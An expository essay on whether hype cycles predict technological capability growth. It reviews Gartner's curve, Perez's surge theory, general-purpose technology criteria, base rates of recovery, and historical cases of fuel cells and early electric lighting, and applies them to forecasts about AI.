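# Hype cycles and the capability growth of general-purpose technologies

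## What hype cycles describe and what capability growth is

A hype cycle is a rise, fall and partial recovery of expectations about a new technology. The term comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm, whose analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle curve in 1995 to help companies decide when to adopt new products. People now use its terms well outside corporate technology planning, especially "trough of disillusionment", Gartner's name for the low point after the peak.

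People use the hype cycle curve to support two opposing forecasts about artificial intelligence. After a celebrated release, they argue that AI has peaked, so progress will slow. After a disappointment, they argue that AI is only in the trough, so it will recover and spread through the economy, as electricity and computing did.

Both forecasts are inferences from what people expect of a technology to what it can do. Capability here means what the best available version of a technology can do, measured on a stated scale such as efficiency, speed or task success. Whether expectations predict capability is an empirical question. The two best-known accounts of the cycle do not answer it, because Gartner's analysts wanted to advise buyers and the economist Carlota Perez wanted to explain how economies absorb new industries.

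### Gartner's curve

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) divides the hype cycle into five main phases. For each phase, it describes the attention a technology receives and the state of the product, which do not change together.

| Phase | Attention and money | Product and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws publicity; perhaps some early venture funding | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing a customer could use |
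| Peak of inflated expectations | Mass-media coverage; start-ups crowd in | Expensive first-generation products that need heavy customisation |
| Trough of disillusionment | Bad press, then little press; vendors merge or fail | Trials continue and vendors repair early faults |
| Slope of enlightenment | Later funding rounds for marketing and sales | Second- and third-generation products; adoption starts below 5% of the potential market |
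| Plateau of productivity | Attention settles at a height that depends on how widely useful the technology is | Products work out of the box; about 30% of the target audience has adopted or is adopting |

The hype cycle chart plots visibility on the vertical axis and maturity on the horizontal axis. A technology in the trough is therefore more mature than it was at the peak. The drop in the line shows only a decline in visibility, since a technology that stopped maturing would stop moving to the right.

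Linden and Fenn set the hype curve beside two older models, the performance S-curve and the adoption curve. An S-curve shows growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off towards a limit. The performance S-curve tracks how good the technology is, and the adoption curve tracks how many customers have it. The hype curve adds human attitudes, and Linden and Fenn attributed its regular shape to the people involved rather than to the technology. In their account, hype typically peaks when adoption is close to zero and products are poor, near the bottom of the performance S-curve. This is a problem for the slowdown forecast, because on Gartner's own drawing the steep part of the performance curve usually comes after the peak in expectations.

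Instant messaging and text messaging are exceptions. Their performance and adoption took off before hype peaked or at the same time, so a peak in hype does not reliably show that a technology is at an early stage either.

Popular accounts of the hype cycle tend to leave out the curve for technical performance. IEEE Spectrum, for example, described the cycle as two graphs, a line of expectations and an S-curve of technology acceptance. Some models do include performance. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) splits the hype cycle into expectations, which arise from social interaction, and technology maturity, which represents technical performance.

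The 2003 report also allows for variation. "Fast-track" technologies pass through the cycle in two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Normal" ones take five to eight years, and "long-fuse" ones, such as e-mail and the internet, take one or two decades. "Ghost" technologies work but stay in the trough because they lack customers, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn listed AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which cycle repeatedly through enthusiasm and disillusionment, sometimes because of only a few prominent articles. They also gave AI as an example of fascination that far exceeds real capabilities. They noted that AI techniques from the 1980s, such as expert systems (programs that applied hand-written rules from specialists), had shrunk to niche uses.

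These categories are sensible descriptions, but they make the curve less useful for forecasting. A technology that falls and returns fits the standard pattern, one that falls and stays down is a ghost, one that never falls is fast-track, and one that keeps falling and returning is a phoenix. An observer can usually tell which label applies only afterwards. The curve would be even less useful if technologies rarely followed the standard pattern. The phoenix label is particularly unhelpful for forecasting AI because it implies further peaks and troughs but gives no reason to think that any one of them is the last.

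Predicting a technology's improvement from its position on Gartner's chart can also mean using the same evidence twice. Gartner's analysts place a technology by a consensus judgment of hype and maturity. They rely mainly on hype at first, then give more weight to evidence of performance and adoption as it accumulates. A technology may therefore reach the slope of enlightenment partly because analysts have already seen it improve.

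Fenn meant the chart as advice on timing. In interviews for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a book chapter on how the technology industry handles inflated promises, she recalled the first version as a warning to adopters, though she thought the serious threats to a company's survival probably came from moving too late. Many readers still take the curve as a tip to get in early and get out before the disappointment. The chapter contrasts this with a more hopeful reading, in which hype, unlike an ordinary boom and bust, includes a "resurrection" after the trough. The slowdown and recovery forecasts resemble these two readings, but they make a claim about the technology instead of advising a buyer. Linden and Fenn drew a narrower lesson, that companies should not adopt a technology just because it is at the peak, nor necessarily abandon it in the trough. They recommended other tools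 even for ranking technologies against one another inside a company.

### Perez's longer cycle and the railway mania

The recovery forecast often rests on a broader historical pattern. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, described five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting more than half a century. A revolution begins with an installation period of two or three turbulent decades, in which firms experiment and speculators invest heavily in the new industries. This period ends in a bubble and a crash. Governments then rein in finance, and in the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy and growth is steadier.

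The British railway mania of the 1840s is a standard example. Perez dated the start of the railway age to 1829 and the collapse to 1847. In 1847, by the estimates she cited, railway investment reached 7% of British national income and nearly 55% of the country's total spending on buildings, machinery and other lasting assets (gross fixed capital formation). The long Victorian boom followed the collapse.

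According to Perez, the mania left behind infrastructure that the boom could use. A railway network needs wide coverage before it is much use, which means heavy spending up front and a long wait for profits. Patient investors might have refused to fund that, but speculators who hoped to resell their shares at a quick gain paid for the network. Perez therefore charted the mania in miles of railway authorised.

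This was a recovery in the use of track already laid. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, credited the leap in the power and speed of engines to Bessemer steel, which replaced brittle, rust-prone iron in the 1860s. That advance in metallurgy came more than a decade after the crash. Locomotives may also have improved a good deal during the 1840s, or hardly at all, but miles of track don't measure that. The railway recovery therefore doesn't show that a technology's capability picks up again after a crash.

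Perez's theory separates the crash from the question of whether the technology works. She argued that by the time of a major bubble, years of experiment have reduced technological uncertainty to a minimum. Canal builders knew they could join any two rivers, but not whether enough customers would pay. In her view, the pattern of surges has more to do with how societies and economies assimilate change than with the nature of technology. If so, we can't infer a technical limit from a crash or technical improvement from the boom that follows. It is doubtful that AI meets her condition of low technological uncertainty, since people disagree about what the next generation of models will be able to do.

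The phases in Perez's scheme are also hard to date. The newsletter Stratechery applied the scheme to the dot-com bubble, arguing that the excess spending, particularly on broadband, funded the infrastructure for two decades of internet growth, and that those decades seemed to be the golden age. Perez disagreed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who met her when she lectured at IBM in 2005, recalled asking her from time to time when deployment would begin. She consistently answered that neither the dot-com crash nor the housing crash had brought the broader financial correction that deployment required. In 2024 she put the information revolution at the "threshold" of a golden age and treated AI as a development within it, comparable to the arrival of plastics midway through the age of mass production. If Perez and those who use her scheme can differ by twenty years over when one phase begins, the scheme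 is a weak basis for judging where AI stands today and an even weaker one for predicting what comes next.

### General-purpose technologies and the selection problem

Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, a concept that goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article in 1995. A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who later compared electricity with information technology, restated the improvement criterion, writing that the technology should "get better over time" and so keep lowering its users' costs.

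*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether generative AI, the family of models that produce text, images and code, meets these criteria. It contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The light bulb raised output per hour as workplaces adopted it, but the extra growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo did more because it allowed firms to redesign their factories and because the core technology kept improving.

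The economists found mixed evidence on diffusion. About 9% of firms in a representative US Census Bureau survey used AI to produce goods or services, while 72% of the mostly large firms in a McKinsey survey used it in at least one business function. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, nearly 40% had used generative AI. That exceeds the 30% at which Gartner's plateau begins, although individual use is a looser standard than adoption by a company. The economists cited coding assistants, interfaces that connect models to robots, and new methods of product design as examples of further inventions. Their evidence of continuing improvement was a long fall in the price of computing and research showing that better algorithms had halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

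They found substantial evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, and they also classed it as an invention that makes research more efficient, as the microscope did. They were more cautious about timing, because economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. The usual example is the delay between electrification and higher factory productivity. They also did not treat past improvement as a guarantee, noting that the features on leading chips have shrunk far more slowly since 2003 and that chipmakers have had to find gains elsewhere.

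Baily and colleagues were interested in productivity, so they looked for improvement at a fixed cost. If a developer gets a better model only by spending ten times as much on training, capability has risen, because the best available model can do more. But nothing has improved by their criterion, because the developer just bought more of the same. Growth in either measure can therefore slow without the other slowing too.

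If continual improvement is part of what makes something a general-purpose technology, then a list of past ones leaves out the candidates that stalled early, which is a problem for the recovery forecast. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that such technologies typically begin in a crude form with few uses, and that observers can confirm their status only once they have developed. In their judgment, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one in 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but engineers could not raise their efficiency enough for them to spread widely, so they do not appear on the lists.

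A hypothetical case shows how large this error can be. Suppose ten technologies look promising and all fall into a trough, after which four keep improving and six stall. Historians later compile a list of general-purpose technologies that includes only the four survivors, so the recovery rate on the list is 100%. A forecaster during the trough would have needed the rate for all ten, which was 40%. Estimating that rate requires data on every technology that looked promising at the time, including those that later failed.

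Electricity and computing can refute the slowdown forecast as a general rule, because one technology whose capability grew steadily while expectations collapsed is enough to show that a collapse does not imply a stall. But they are not evidence that a technology now in a trough will probably recover, because the sample includes only technologies that succeeded.

Economic theory does not establish a regular pattern either. According to Bekar and colleagues, only the first generation of formal models after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg predicted that a general-purpose technology must bring an economic slowdown or a productivity surge, and theorists designed those models to produce that result. In later models, a technology can renew growth without a slowdown or a surge.

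### Four records and a test

Much of the confusion comes from running together four records that have separate data and can move in different directions.

Expectations are what people say and believe about a technology's future, as shown in press coverage, analysts' ratings and published forecasts. Investment is the money people commit, whether as venture funding, research grants or miles of railway authorised and built. Adoption is how many people or firms use the technology and how much they use it. It is convenient to record the economic returns to those users under adoption too, as long as wide use is not mistaken for high returns. Capability is what the best available version can do. For the railways of the 1840s, the 7% of national income invested in them belongs to investment, passenger and freight traffic to adoption, and the speed and pulling power of the best locomotive to capability.

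Expectations and capability are recorded separately, but they can still influence each other. The most plausible mechanism for the forecast slowdown is that disappointment drives away money that research needs, so a fall in expectations could slow capability growth after some delay. *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, includes roughly this kind of link. In its model, expectations respond to performance and are amplified by media attention, while adoption leads to reinvestment and further progress, with diminishing returns as performance nears a limit. Preliminary runs produced an overshoot in expectations like the one hype-cycle narratives describe. This shows that such feedback could work, but not how strong it has been for any real technology, and the study itself describes the empirical evidence on hype cycles as mixed.

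Historical cases can supply that evidence if one handles the dates with care. The peak and the trough have to come from expectations or investment alone. If a historian dates the end of the trough to the year in which the technology "finally worked", capability will rise after the trough by construction, which repeats the circularity in Gartner's placements. The next step is to choose a capability measure with values before the peak, between peak and trough, and after the trough. The yearly growth rate over any of these intervals is

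g = ln(y₂/y₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where y₁ and y₂ are the measured capability at the start and end of the interval, t₁ and t₂ are the dates in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm turns proportional growth into a steady number: a technology that doubles every three years has the same g throughout, however large the absolute gains become.

If the slowdown forecast is right, g should be clearly lower after the peak than before it. If g is about the same in all three intervals, the fall in expectations carried no information about capability. The recovery forecast, if it is about capability and not only adoption, implies that g dips and then rises again. The last interval should be long enough to include the delayed effect of a funding cut.

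The formula suits quantities with a true zero, such as speed or the length of task a system can complete. It suits test scores less well, because a score capped at 100% must flatten as it nears the cap, however fast the technology improves. For an index with an arbitrary zero, comparing points gained per year works better.

Graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, are one example. Baily and colleagues compared a $349 card from 2007, which delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), with a $299 card from 2024 that delivered 15.1. The ratio is about 50. Dividing its natural logarithm, 3.92, by 17 years gives g = 0.23, or 23% a year, so performance doubled every three years. These were modestly priced cards and not the fastest on sale, so the figure measures growth in the performance available at a roughly constant price. A strict capability series would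 follow the best card of each year.

The example also shows why one long interval is not enough. If progress had stopped completely for three of those years and run at 28% a year in the other fourteen, the total would still be 3.92 and the average 23%.

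## How well the hype cycle has fitted technologies since 1995

Gartner's charts go back three decades, but few people have used them to check how many technologies passed through the five phases in order. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that the model's popularity with corporate clients seemed to have become its justification, and that researchers had had little success verifying it with data.

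Existing tests use either Gartner's own placements or an outside measure of attention, such as news articles, research publications or web searches. Gartner's placements should favour the cycle, because every technology on a chart sits on the same line. An analyst can record that a technology is following a different path only by taking it off the chart.

### Following technologies from chart to chart

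Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles. They found inconsistencies connected with Gartner's reports, so they proposed a looser approach of looking for the peak, disappointment and recovery within older life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle itself. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) had already compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and found that hype patterns vary a lot.

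Two counts of completed cycles came from outside academic research. One is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which the venture capitalist Michael Mullany wrote after he searched for a retrospective of Gartner's charts and found nothing useful. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had a wide range of outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people no longer remark on it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which looked nearly finished in 1995, took decades longer to mature.

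Mullany reviewed every emerging-technology chart from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, and he could name only a handful that had moved from the first phase to the last. He attributed the curve's reputation to flaws in people's memory. People readily recall technologies that were overhyped and then succeeded, because they still use them, and forget the ones that vanished. They also tend to remember their own predictions as better than they were.

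The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024 in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

The Economist's two estimates together imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough. This follows if four in ten of those that enter it recover, and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies. Out of 100 technologies, roughly 20 would enter the trough and recover, 30 would enter it and not recover, and 50 would never have a recognisable trough. This assumes that The Economist counted the same technologies in both estimates and meant the same thing by rising again and reaching widespread adoption.

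The base rate for the recovery forecast is therefore around 40%, which includes the failures that a list of successful general-purpose technologies leaves out. The figure is rough, and the article gives neither the number of technologies behind it nor the criteria for counting one as having risen again. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, whom The Economist quoted, called the underlying material "vibe-based data". Many entries on Gartner's charts are also products with only one or two uses, and a technology with applications across the economy may have better odds. How much better is unknown, because nobody has a list of the failed candidates for general-purpose status.

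### How the counts can go wrong

Mullany and The Economist disagree about cloud computing and 3D printing. Mullany counts both among the handful of technologies that completed the cycle. The Economist wrote that cloud computing rose in "a pretty straight line", with no euphoria and no bust, and listed the 3D printer in every home among the ideas that had not come back.

Both accounts could be right. Mullany used Gartner's charts, on which cloud computing did pass through the phases, while The Economist described how the use of cloud computing grew. Whether 3D printing completed the cycle depends on whether "the technology" means the machines in general or a printer in every home. The count of completed cycles can therefore change with the definition of the technology and the record used, even when people agree on the facts.

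Counting every disappearance from the charts as a failure is another source of error, and it makes the cycle look worse than it is. A technology may leave because it failed, because it came into common use, or because Gartner wanted room for others. IEEE Spectrum gave the example of wireless communications, which was halfway up the first slope in 1995, reached the peak in 2000, and then dropped off the chart because it was no longer a technology of the future. Gartner (2019) decided to feature technologies that had not appeared before, so it retired most of the previous year's entries, though it added that they were still important. The 2019 chart showed 29 of the more than 2,000 technologies that Gartner tracked.

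The review's end date can distort the count in the same direction. A technology that entered the trough in 2014 had only two years to recover before Mullany's review ended. Some technologies counted as lost may just need more time. The Economist allowed for this when it wrote that certain technologies had not come back, "at least not yet".

Gartner's analysts also missed many of the period's important technologies until they were well established. Smartphones, for instance, first appeared on the 2006 chart already on the slope of enlightenment, apparently without ever having been at the peak. A reviewer who finds a technology only on the later part of the curve may wrongly conclude that it went through the whole cycle. The Economist's list of technologies that skipped the bust also includes solar power and social media, and IEEE Spectrum adds nuclear energy, which grew quickly and then stagnated.

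None of these corrections would be nearly enough on its own to raise the share from a fifth to a majority, but they are reason to treat 20% and 40% as rough estimates.

### What the rates measure

Mullany and The Economist measured success by adoption, so a technology completes the cycle when many people or firms use it. The 60% of technologies that stay in the trough did not find a large market, but some of them may have improved the whole time. A home 3D printer, for example, could become faster and cheaper every year and still have few buyers. A technology may also spread widely after its performance has levelled off, as users find new things to do with it.

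So these rates are relevant to whether a disappointing technology will spread. But the slowdown forecast depends on how often capability growth slows after a peak, which can't be estimated from them. Even a perfect record of completed cycles would not be enough, because Gartner does not record performance separately when it places technologies on the cycle.

Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, appears to have misread a ranking of prominent technologies as a test of the hype cycle. Truong wrote that a study of 151 emerging technologies had demonstrated that most of them go through all five stages before gaining widespread acceptance. According to the abstract of that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners*, Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020) used six indices of their own design to rank the 151 technologies on Gartner's charts from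 2008 to 2017. The abstract doesn't give the share of technologies that completed the cycle. A high rank cannot mean that a technology had reached the plateau, because quantum computing ranked third and autonomous vehicles sixth, and neither was in widespread use by 2017.

Truong's own study scored tweets about generative AI for sentiment and emotion over time. These scores measure expectations more directly than an analyst's placement of the technology on the hype cycle. They could show whether opinion rises, falls and recovers, but not whether the AI models were improving.

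### A bell curve added to an S-curve

The shape of the hype cycle has a simple mathematical construction. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer set it out in 2010, and *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) uses it to describe an earlier wave of AI. The construction adds two curves:

V(t) = H(t) + M(t)

V, the height of Gartner's curve at time t, is the sum of H and M. H is a bell curve of expectations, which rises and then falls back to zero. M is an S-curve of maturity, which grows slowly at first because early investment produces little improvement. Early on, H makes up almost all of V. The trough comes after H has collapsed and before M has grown enough to replace it, and the slope of enlightenment is M alone.

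H and M can't be added directly because they have different units. A researcher might measure expectations in news articles per month and maturity in efficiency or failure rate. Giving M a weight that converts maturity into visibility fixes this, so that V is the attention a technology gets from hype plus the attention it gets because it works. But the weight is a free choice, and it sets the height of the plateau. The fix also assumes that mature technologies stay visible, whereas wireless communications left the chart because it had become established.

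Suppose that the formula is right anyway. A worked example shows how little the trough can reveal. Let expectations be

H(t) = exp(−(t − 2)²)

with t in years, so that hype peaks at a height of 1 in year 2. Now compare two technologies with exactly the same hype. The first matures along the S-curve

M(t) = 0.8 / (1 + exp(−(t − 7)))

which passes its midpoint in year 7 and levels off at 0.8. The second never matures at all, so M = 0 throughout.

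| Year | Hype, H | Maturity of the first, M | Visibility of the first | Visibility of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The two are at 0.06 and 0.02 in year 4, near the bottom of the trough, and at 0.76 and zero by year 10. The peak is near 1, so an analyst who places technologies on a chart by judgment would not notice the gap in year 4.

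Suppose, more generously, that someone measures visibility with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.05, or 5% of the peak. In year 4 they get a reading of exactly 0.056, the value for a technology that will succeed. That reading is only 1.33 times as likely for the successful technology as for the failed one, so it moves the odds of recovery from 0.67 to 0.89, raising the probability from The Economist's 40% to 47%. A reading on the successful path in year 5 would by itself raise 40% to about 80%, and one in year 6 would almost settle the question. By then, though, the recovery has already begun, and visibility is more than three times its year-4 level.

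Other numbers would give other probabilities, but a deep trough always has this problem. Since H cannot be negative, M can be no higher than the line. A line near zero therefore means that maturity is still low, whether or not it is growing. A third technology that had stalled permanently at the maturity the first one reached in year 4 would have the same reading as the first that year.

The same example counts against the slowdown forecast. Between years 2 and 4, the first technology loses 94% of its visibility while its maturity grows sevenfold. Its growth rate g is 1.00 in the two years before the peak and 0.98 in the two years after it, then falls to 0.79 between years 4 and 7 and 0.21 between years 7 and 10. Proportional growth therefore barely changes while visibility collapses, and slows during the slope of enlightenment, when visibility recovers. This pattern follows from the assumed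 S-curve and is not evidence about real technologies. But someone who accepts the standard construction cannot also read the fall from the peak as a sign that improvement has slowed.

Anyone able to measure M directly could easily tell the two cases apart in year 4, because performance would have grown sevenfold in two years in one and stayed at zero in the other.

### Models of where the curve comes from

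Adding two curves reproduces the hype cycle's shape but does not explain why expectations overshoot or why they later recover.

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2018), in *Hype Cycle Dynamics*, derived the peak and the trough from the way experts share information. In their model, experts put assessments of a new technology into a common pool, and investors take the number of assessments in the pool as a sign of how promising the technology is. Each assessment starts out enthusiastic but is more likely to turn sceptical the longer it stays in the pool, as flaws come to light. Experts read the oldest assessments first. If an expert finds an enthusiastic assessment, they return a fresh one to the pool and keep reading, but if they find a sceptical one, they remove it and leave.

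At first the pool is small and the waits are short, so experts find almost nothing but enthusiasm and the pool grows. As it grows, the waits get longer, more assessments have turned sceptical by the time anyone reads them, and the pool starts to shrink. The delay in forming opinions produces both the boom and the bust. The model does not require anyone to be foolish or the technology to change. Hashemi and colleagues left out technical performance to isolate the human part of the curve.

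*Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) presents a model that generates the complete hype cycle from social dynamics alone, including the slope of enlightenment. It shows that expectations can recover without any change in how well the technology works or how many people use it. The two-curve formula, by contrast, attributes this recovery to real improvement in the technology.

*Modeling Hype*, the simulation presented at a System Dynamics conference in 2026, attributes recovery to a different cause, improving capability. Disappointment slows adoption for a while, and expectations then recover as the technology gets better. The depth and timing of the trough depend on how strongly the media respond, how slowly people adjust their expectations and how fast developers learn. Only the last has to do with the technology, so a deep trough in this model could mean slow technical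 progress, or a strong media response and a public that is slow to adjust. The model has not yet been fitted to data from real industries.

We cannot tell which of these models is right from the shape of the curve or a qualitative match with data, because quite different mechanisms produce much the same curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* derived hype-shaped curves from the way research impact grows, and they roughly fitted its publication data on organic light-emitting diodes, a display technology. Research impact, expert opinion and media attention can all rise, fall and rise again for different reasons.

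An independent record of performance would distinguish the social explanation from the one based on capability. The record would support the social explanation if expectations recovered while efficiency and cost stayed the same, and the capability explanation if recovery regularly followed measured improvements. This matters for the recovery forecast because, on the social account, even a completed hype cycle is no evidence that the technology got better, since it could have just come back into fashion.

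The models also differ on whether expectations affect the technology. In *Modeling Hype*, they affect it through reinvestment, so a disappointment can harm the technology. Hashemi and colleagues' model includes no technical progress for expectations to affect.

### Stationary fuel cells after the peak of 2001

A fuel cell uses a chemical reaction to make electricity from hydrogen, or from a fuel that contains it, such as natural gas, without burning the fuel. Stationary fuel cells supply buildings and power networks, while mobile ones are meant for vehicles. The principle dates from the nineteenth century but was long neglected until people in German-speaking countries rediscovered it between 1993 and 1997. By the end of the decade, fuel cells were a fashionable answer to energy supply problems.

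Ruef and Markard (2010) studied what happened after enthusiasm for fuel cells faded. They observed that writers on the hype cycle often leave the vertical axis undefined, so they measured media attention in the German-language press. Attention peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, one of Germany's main newspapers, carried 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Expectations then fell sharply, and there were also technical setbacks. In 2002 Siemens and several utilities abandoned a project with European and American public funding that was to combine a one-megawatt fuel cell with a small gas turbine, because nobody sold a turbine of the right size.

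Ruef and Markard found that innovation activities, which they tracked with indicators including patents and conferences, remained largely unaffected, whereas the slowdown forecast implied that work on the technology would contract. The number of one-off conferences peaked in 2002, a year after newspaper coverage, and then declined somewhat, as one would expect of events that depend on public interest. Ruef and Markard gave more weight to regular conference series, which need returning organisers and participants, and read these as a sign of sustained interest.

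Ruef and Markard offered two explanations. The first is that people lowered only some of their expectations. General expectations about the technology, such as what fuel cells would do and how soon, fell after 2001. Broader frames about society's problems and what might solve them persisted. Because these frames do not depend on any one technology's results, they still gave people a reason to work on fuel cells. New ideas even appeared after the peak. The term "virtual power plant", for many small generators run as if they were one, first appeared in the daily press in 2003.

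The second explanation is that the hype had left institutions behind. Once a field has regular conferences and funding programmes, each participant makes it more worthwhile for the others to stay. Because of the hype, developers also had to deliver what they had said fuel cells would achieve. Public commitments grew during the disappointment. From 2003 the European Union assigned an extra €2.8 billion to two hydrogen and fuel-cell projects for 2005 to 2015.

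Later work by some of the same researchers complicates this result. In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) found that individual organisations differed in how sensitive they were to the change in mood, depending on how firmly fuel cells fitted their strategy, how much they needed outside approval, and their role in the field. Together, the organisations' reactions changed the pace and direction of innovation and which organisations took part. This is hard to reconcile with activity that carried on "largely unaffected", although an aggregate such as the number of patents can hold steady while some firms leave and others change what they work on.

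Evidence on hydrogen more broadly is even less reassuring. *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* (Bakker and Budde, 2011) described a hydrogen community struggling to raise research money, especially from private sources, after a decade of hype. Its members felt that their own earlier promises had caused the difficulty. The slowdown forecast depends on this mechanism, in which earlier hype reduces later funding. But private funding was tight in many fields after the 2008 financial crisis, so hydrogen researchers may have blamed their reputation for a shortage that the crisis partly caused.

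Bakker and Budde also explained why researchers seldom moderate their promises during a boom, even if they expect disappointment to follow. Modest promises would benefit the whole field later, but a researcher who makes them alone risks losing funding to bolder rivals. They compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared pasture gains by grazing more animals until the grass is gone. Since researchers can hardly restrain themselves, Bakker and Budde thought sponsors would have to discount their promises.

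In their follow-up paper, *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde (2012) concluded that the disappointment mostly hurt the parts of the field where high expectations had not turned into stable institutions and long-term commitments. This suggests how the conflicting findings may fit together, and it agrees with Ruef and Markard's second explanation. Multi-year public programmes and established conference series could outlast a change of mood, whereas private investors who had not yet committed could walk away. On this reading, the effect of a trough on research depends on how much of the money is already committed and for how long, which the height of a curve of expectations does not show.

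Even in this well-documented case, the records of patents, conferences and budgets measure effort rather than capability, and effort can continue for years with little technical result. Fuel cells may be an example, given what Bekar and colleagues concluded about their efficiency. A test of capability would compare the efficiency, working life and cost per kilowatt of the best stationary units before and after 2001.

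## Electricity from the 1880s to the 1970s

Unlike the fuel-cell case, power stations have a record of capability. Their thermal efficiency is the share of a fuel's energy that they turn into electricity. Thomas Edison's 1882 New York station had an efficiency of 2.5%, according to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. The average American coal plant became more than ten times as efficient over 80 years and then stayed at 32–34% for the next 50, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010). A rise from 3% to 33% in 80 years is a growth rate g of 3.0% a year.

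Electrical shares collapsed twice during that climb, in London in 1882 and in New York after 1929. The climb itself ended around 1960.

### The Brush boom of 1882

Electric lighting began with two kinds of lamp. Arc lamps, which pass a current across a gap between two carbon rods, suited streets and railway stations but were far too harsh for a living room. Incandescent lamps, which have a thin glowing filament inside a glass bulb, could light homes and offices. This market was more lucrative, but the technology it needed was more difficult. The Anglo-American Brush company owned the rights outside the Americas to American inventor Charles Brush's arc system, and it also bought rights to an incandescent lamp. It then sold regional rights to other companies, which raised the money from the public.

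According to *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2011), shares in Brush rose by about 220% between April and June 1882, and shares in Hammond, which sold and installed Brush equipment, rose by about 480%. By the end of December, both had lost 80% of their peak value. In *Electric Lighting*, a report written in the summer of 1882, the New Zealand Herald's London correspondent described a "mania for electric companies" and £4 Brush shares selling at £39.

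Share prices were a poor guide even to what informed people expected of the technology, and The Economist's view of it hardly changed as the shares rose and fell. In May 1882, close to the peak, it wrote that "the electric light is very probably a great invention" but warned that the pioneer companies might not prosper, as had happened after the railway mania. In December, after the crash, it still expected electricity to pay off eventually, though not for the over-eager investors of 1882, according to a note in *Shorting the Future?* (2020), the published version of the study.

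The timing of share price movements doesn't fit the explanation, often given by historians, that the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882 caused the industry's troubles. The Act let local authorities buy out private suppliers after 21 years for little more than the value of their equipment. The first draft, in April, allowed the companies only seven years, yet Brush shares rose sharply in the following weeks and fell after Parliament had made the terms more generous. Kennedy and Delargy acknowledged that their statistical test of these movements was fragile, but they also found that companies formed to supply electricity abroad, where the Act did not apply, did just as badly.

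They blamed the equipment because Brush's dynamos (machines that turn motion into electric current) were expensive and could power too few lamps, and until 1884 the company had no generator for its incandescent lamps. The 2020 version puts more of the blame on Brush's managers. In 1882 the company paid shareholders about £268,000 in dividends, more than half of what it had received for regional rights that year, when it could have spent the money on fixing the machines.

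Investors had learned that the equipment on sale was bad, so the fall in their expectations was evidence of its capability in 1882, but it gave very little indication of how fast the equipment would improve.

The data for 1882 are too sparse for the growth test from the first section. Public power stations barely existed before the boom, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare. Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, gives thermal efficiencies of 3% for 1880 and 22% for 1947, or growth of 3.0% a year, but the interval is too long to reveal a pause in the 1880s. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1997), put Edison's lamp at 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and the carbon-filament lamps of 1900 at 3.7. Efficacy, the light a lamp gives off per watt, therefore grew by about 2.1% a year, but these two figures don't show the trough either.

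The limited evidence from the trough suggests that work continued in the United States. Edison filed more patents in 1883 than in any other year except 1881 and 1882. His engineers were fixing leaky insulation and faulty wiring in New York and learning to run two generators together. By 1886 he was ready to use the New York station as a model for others.

The crash seriously damaged Britain's electrical industry. For a decade, new investment rarely exceeded 20% of the 1882 rate, and for companies that made electrical equipment it was closer to 10%. By 1890 Britain had fallen behind the United States and Germany in the number and efficiency of its power stations and in how much its engineers experimented. Changes at one of the country's strongest electrical firms also contributed. Sir William Siemens, who ran it, died in 1883, and his brother concentrated the British branch on undersea telegraph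 cables.

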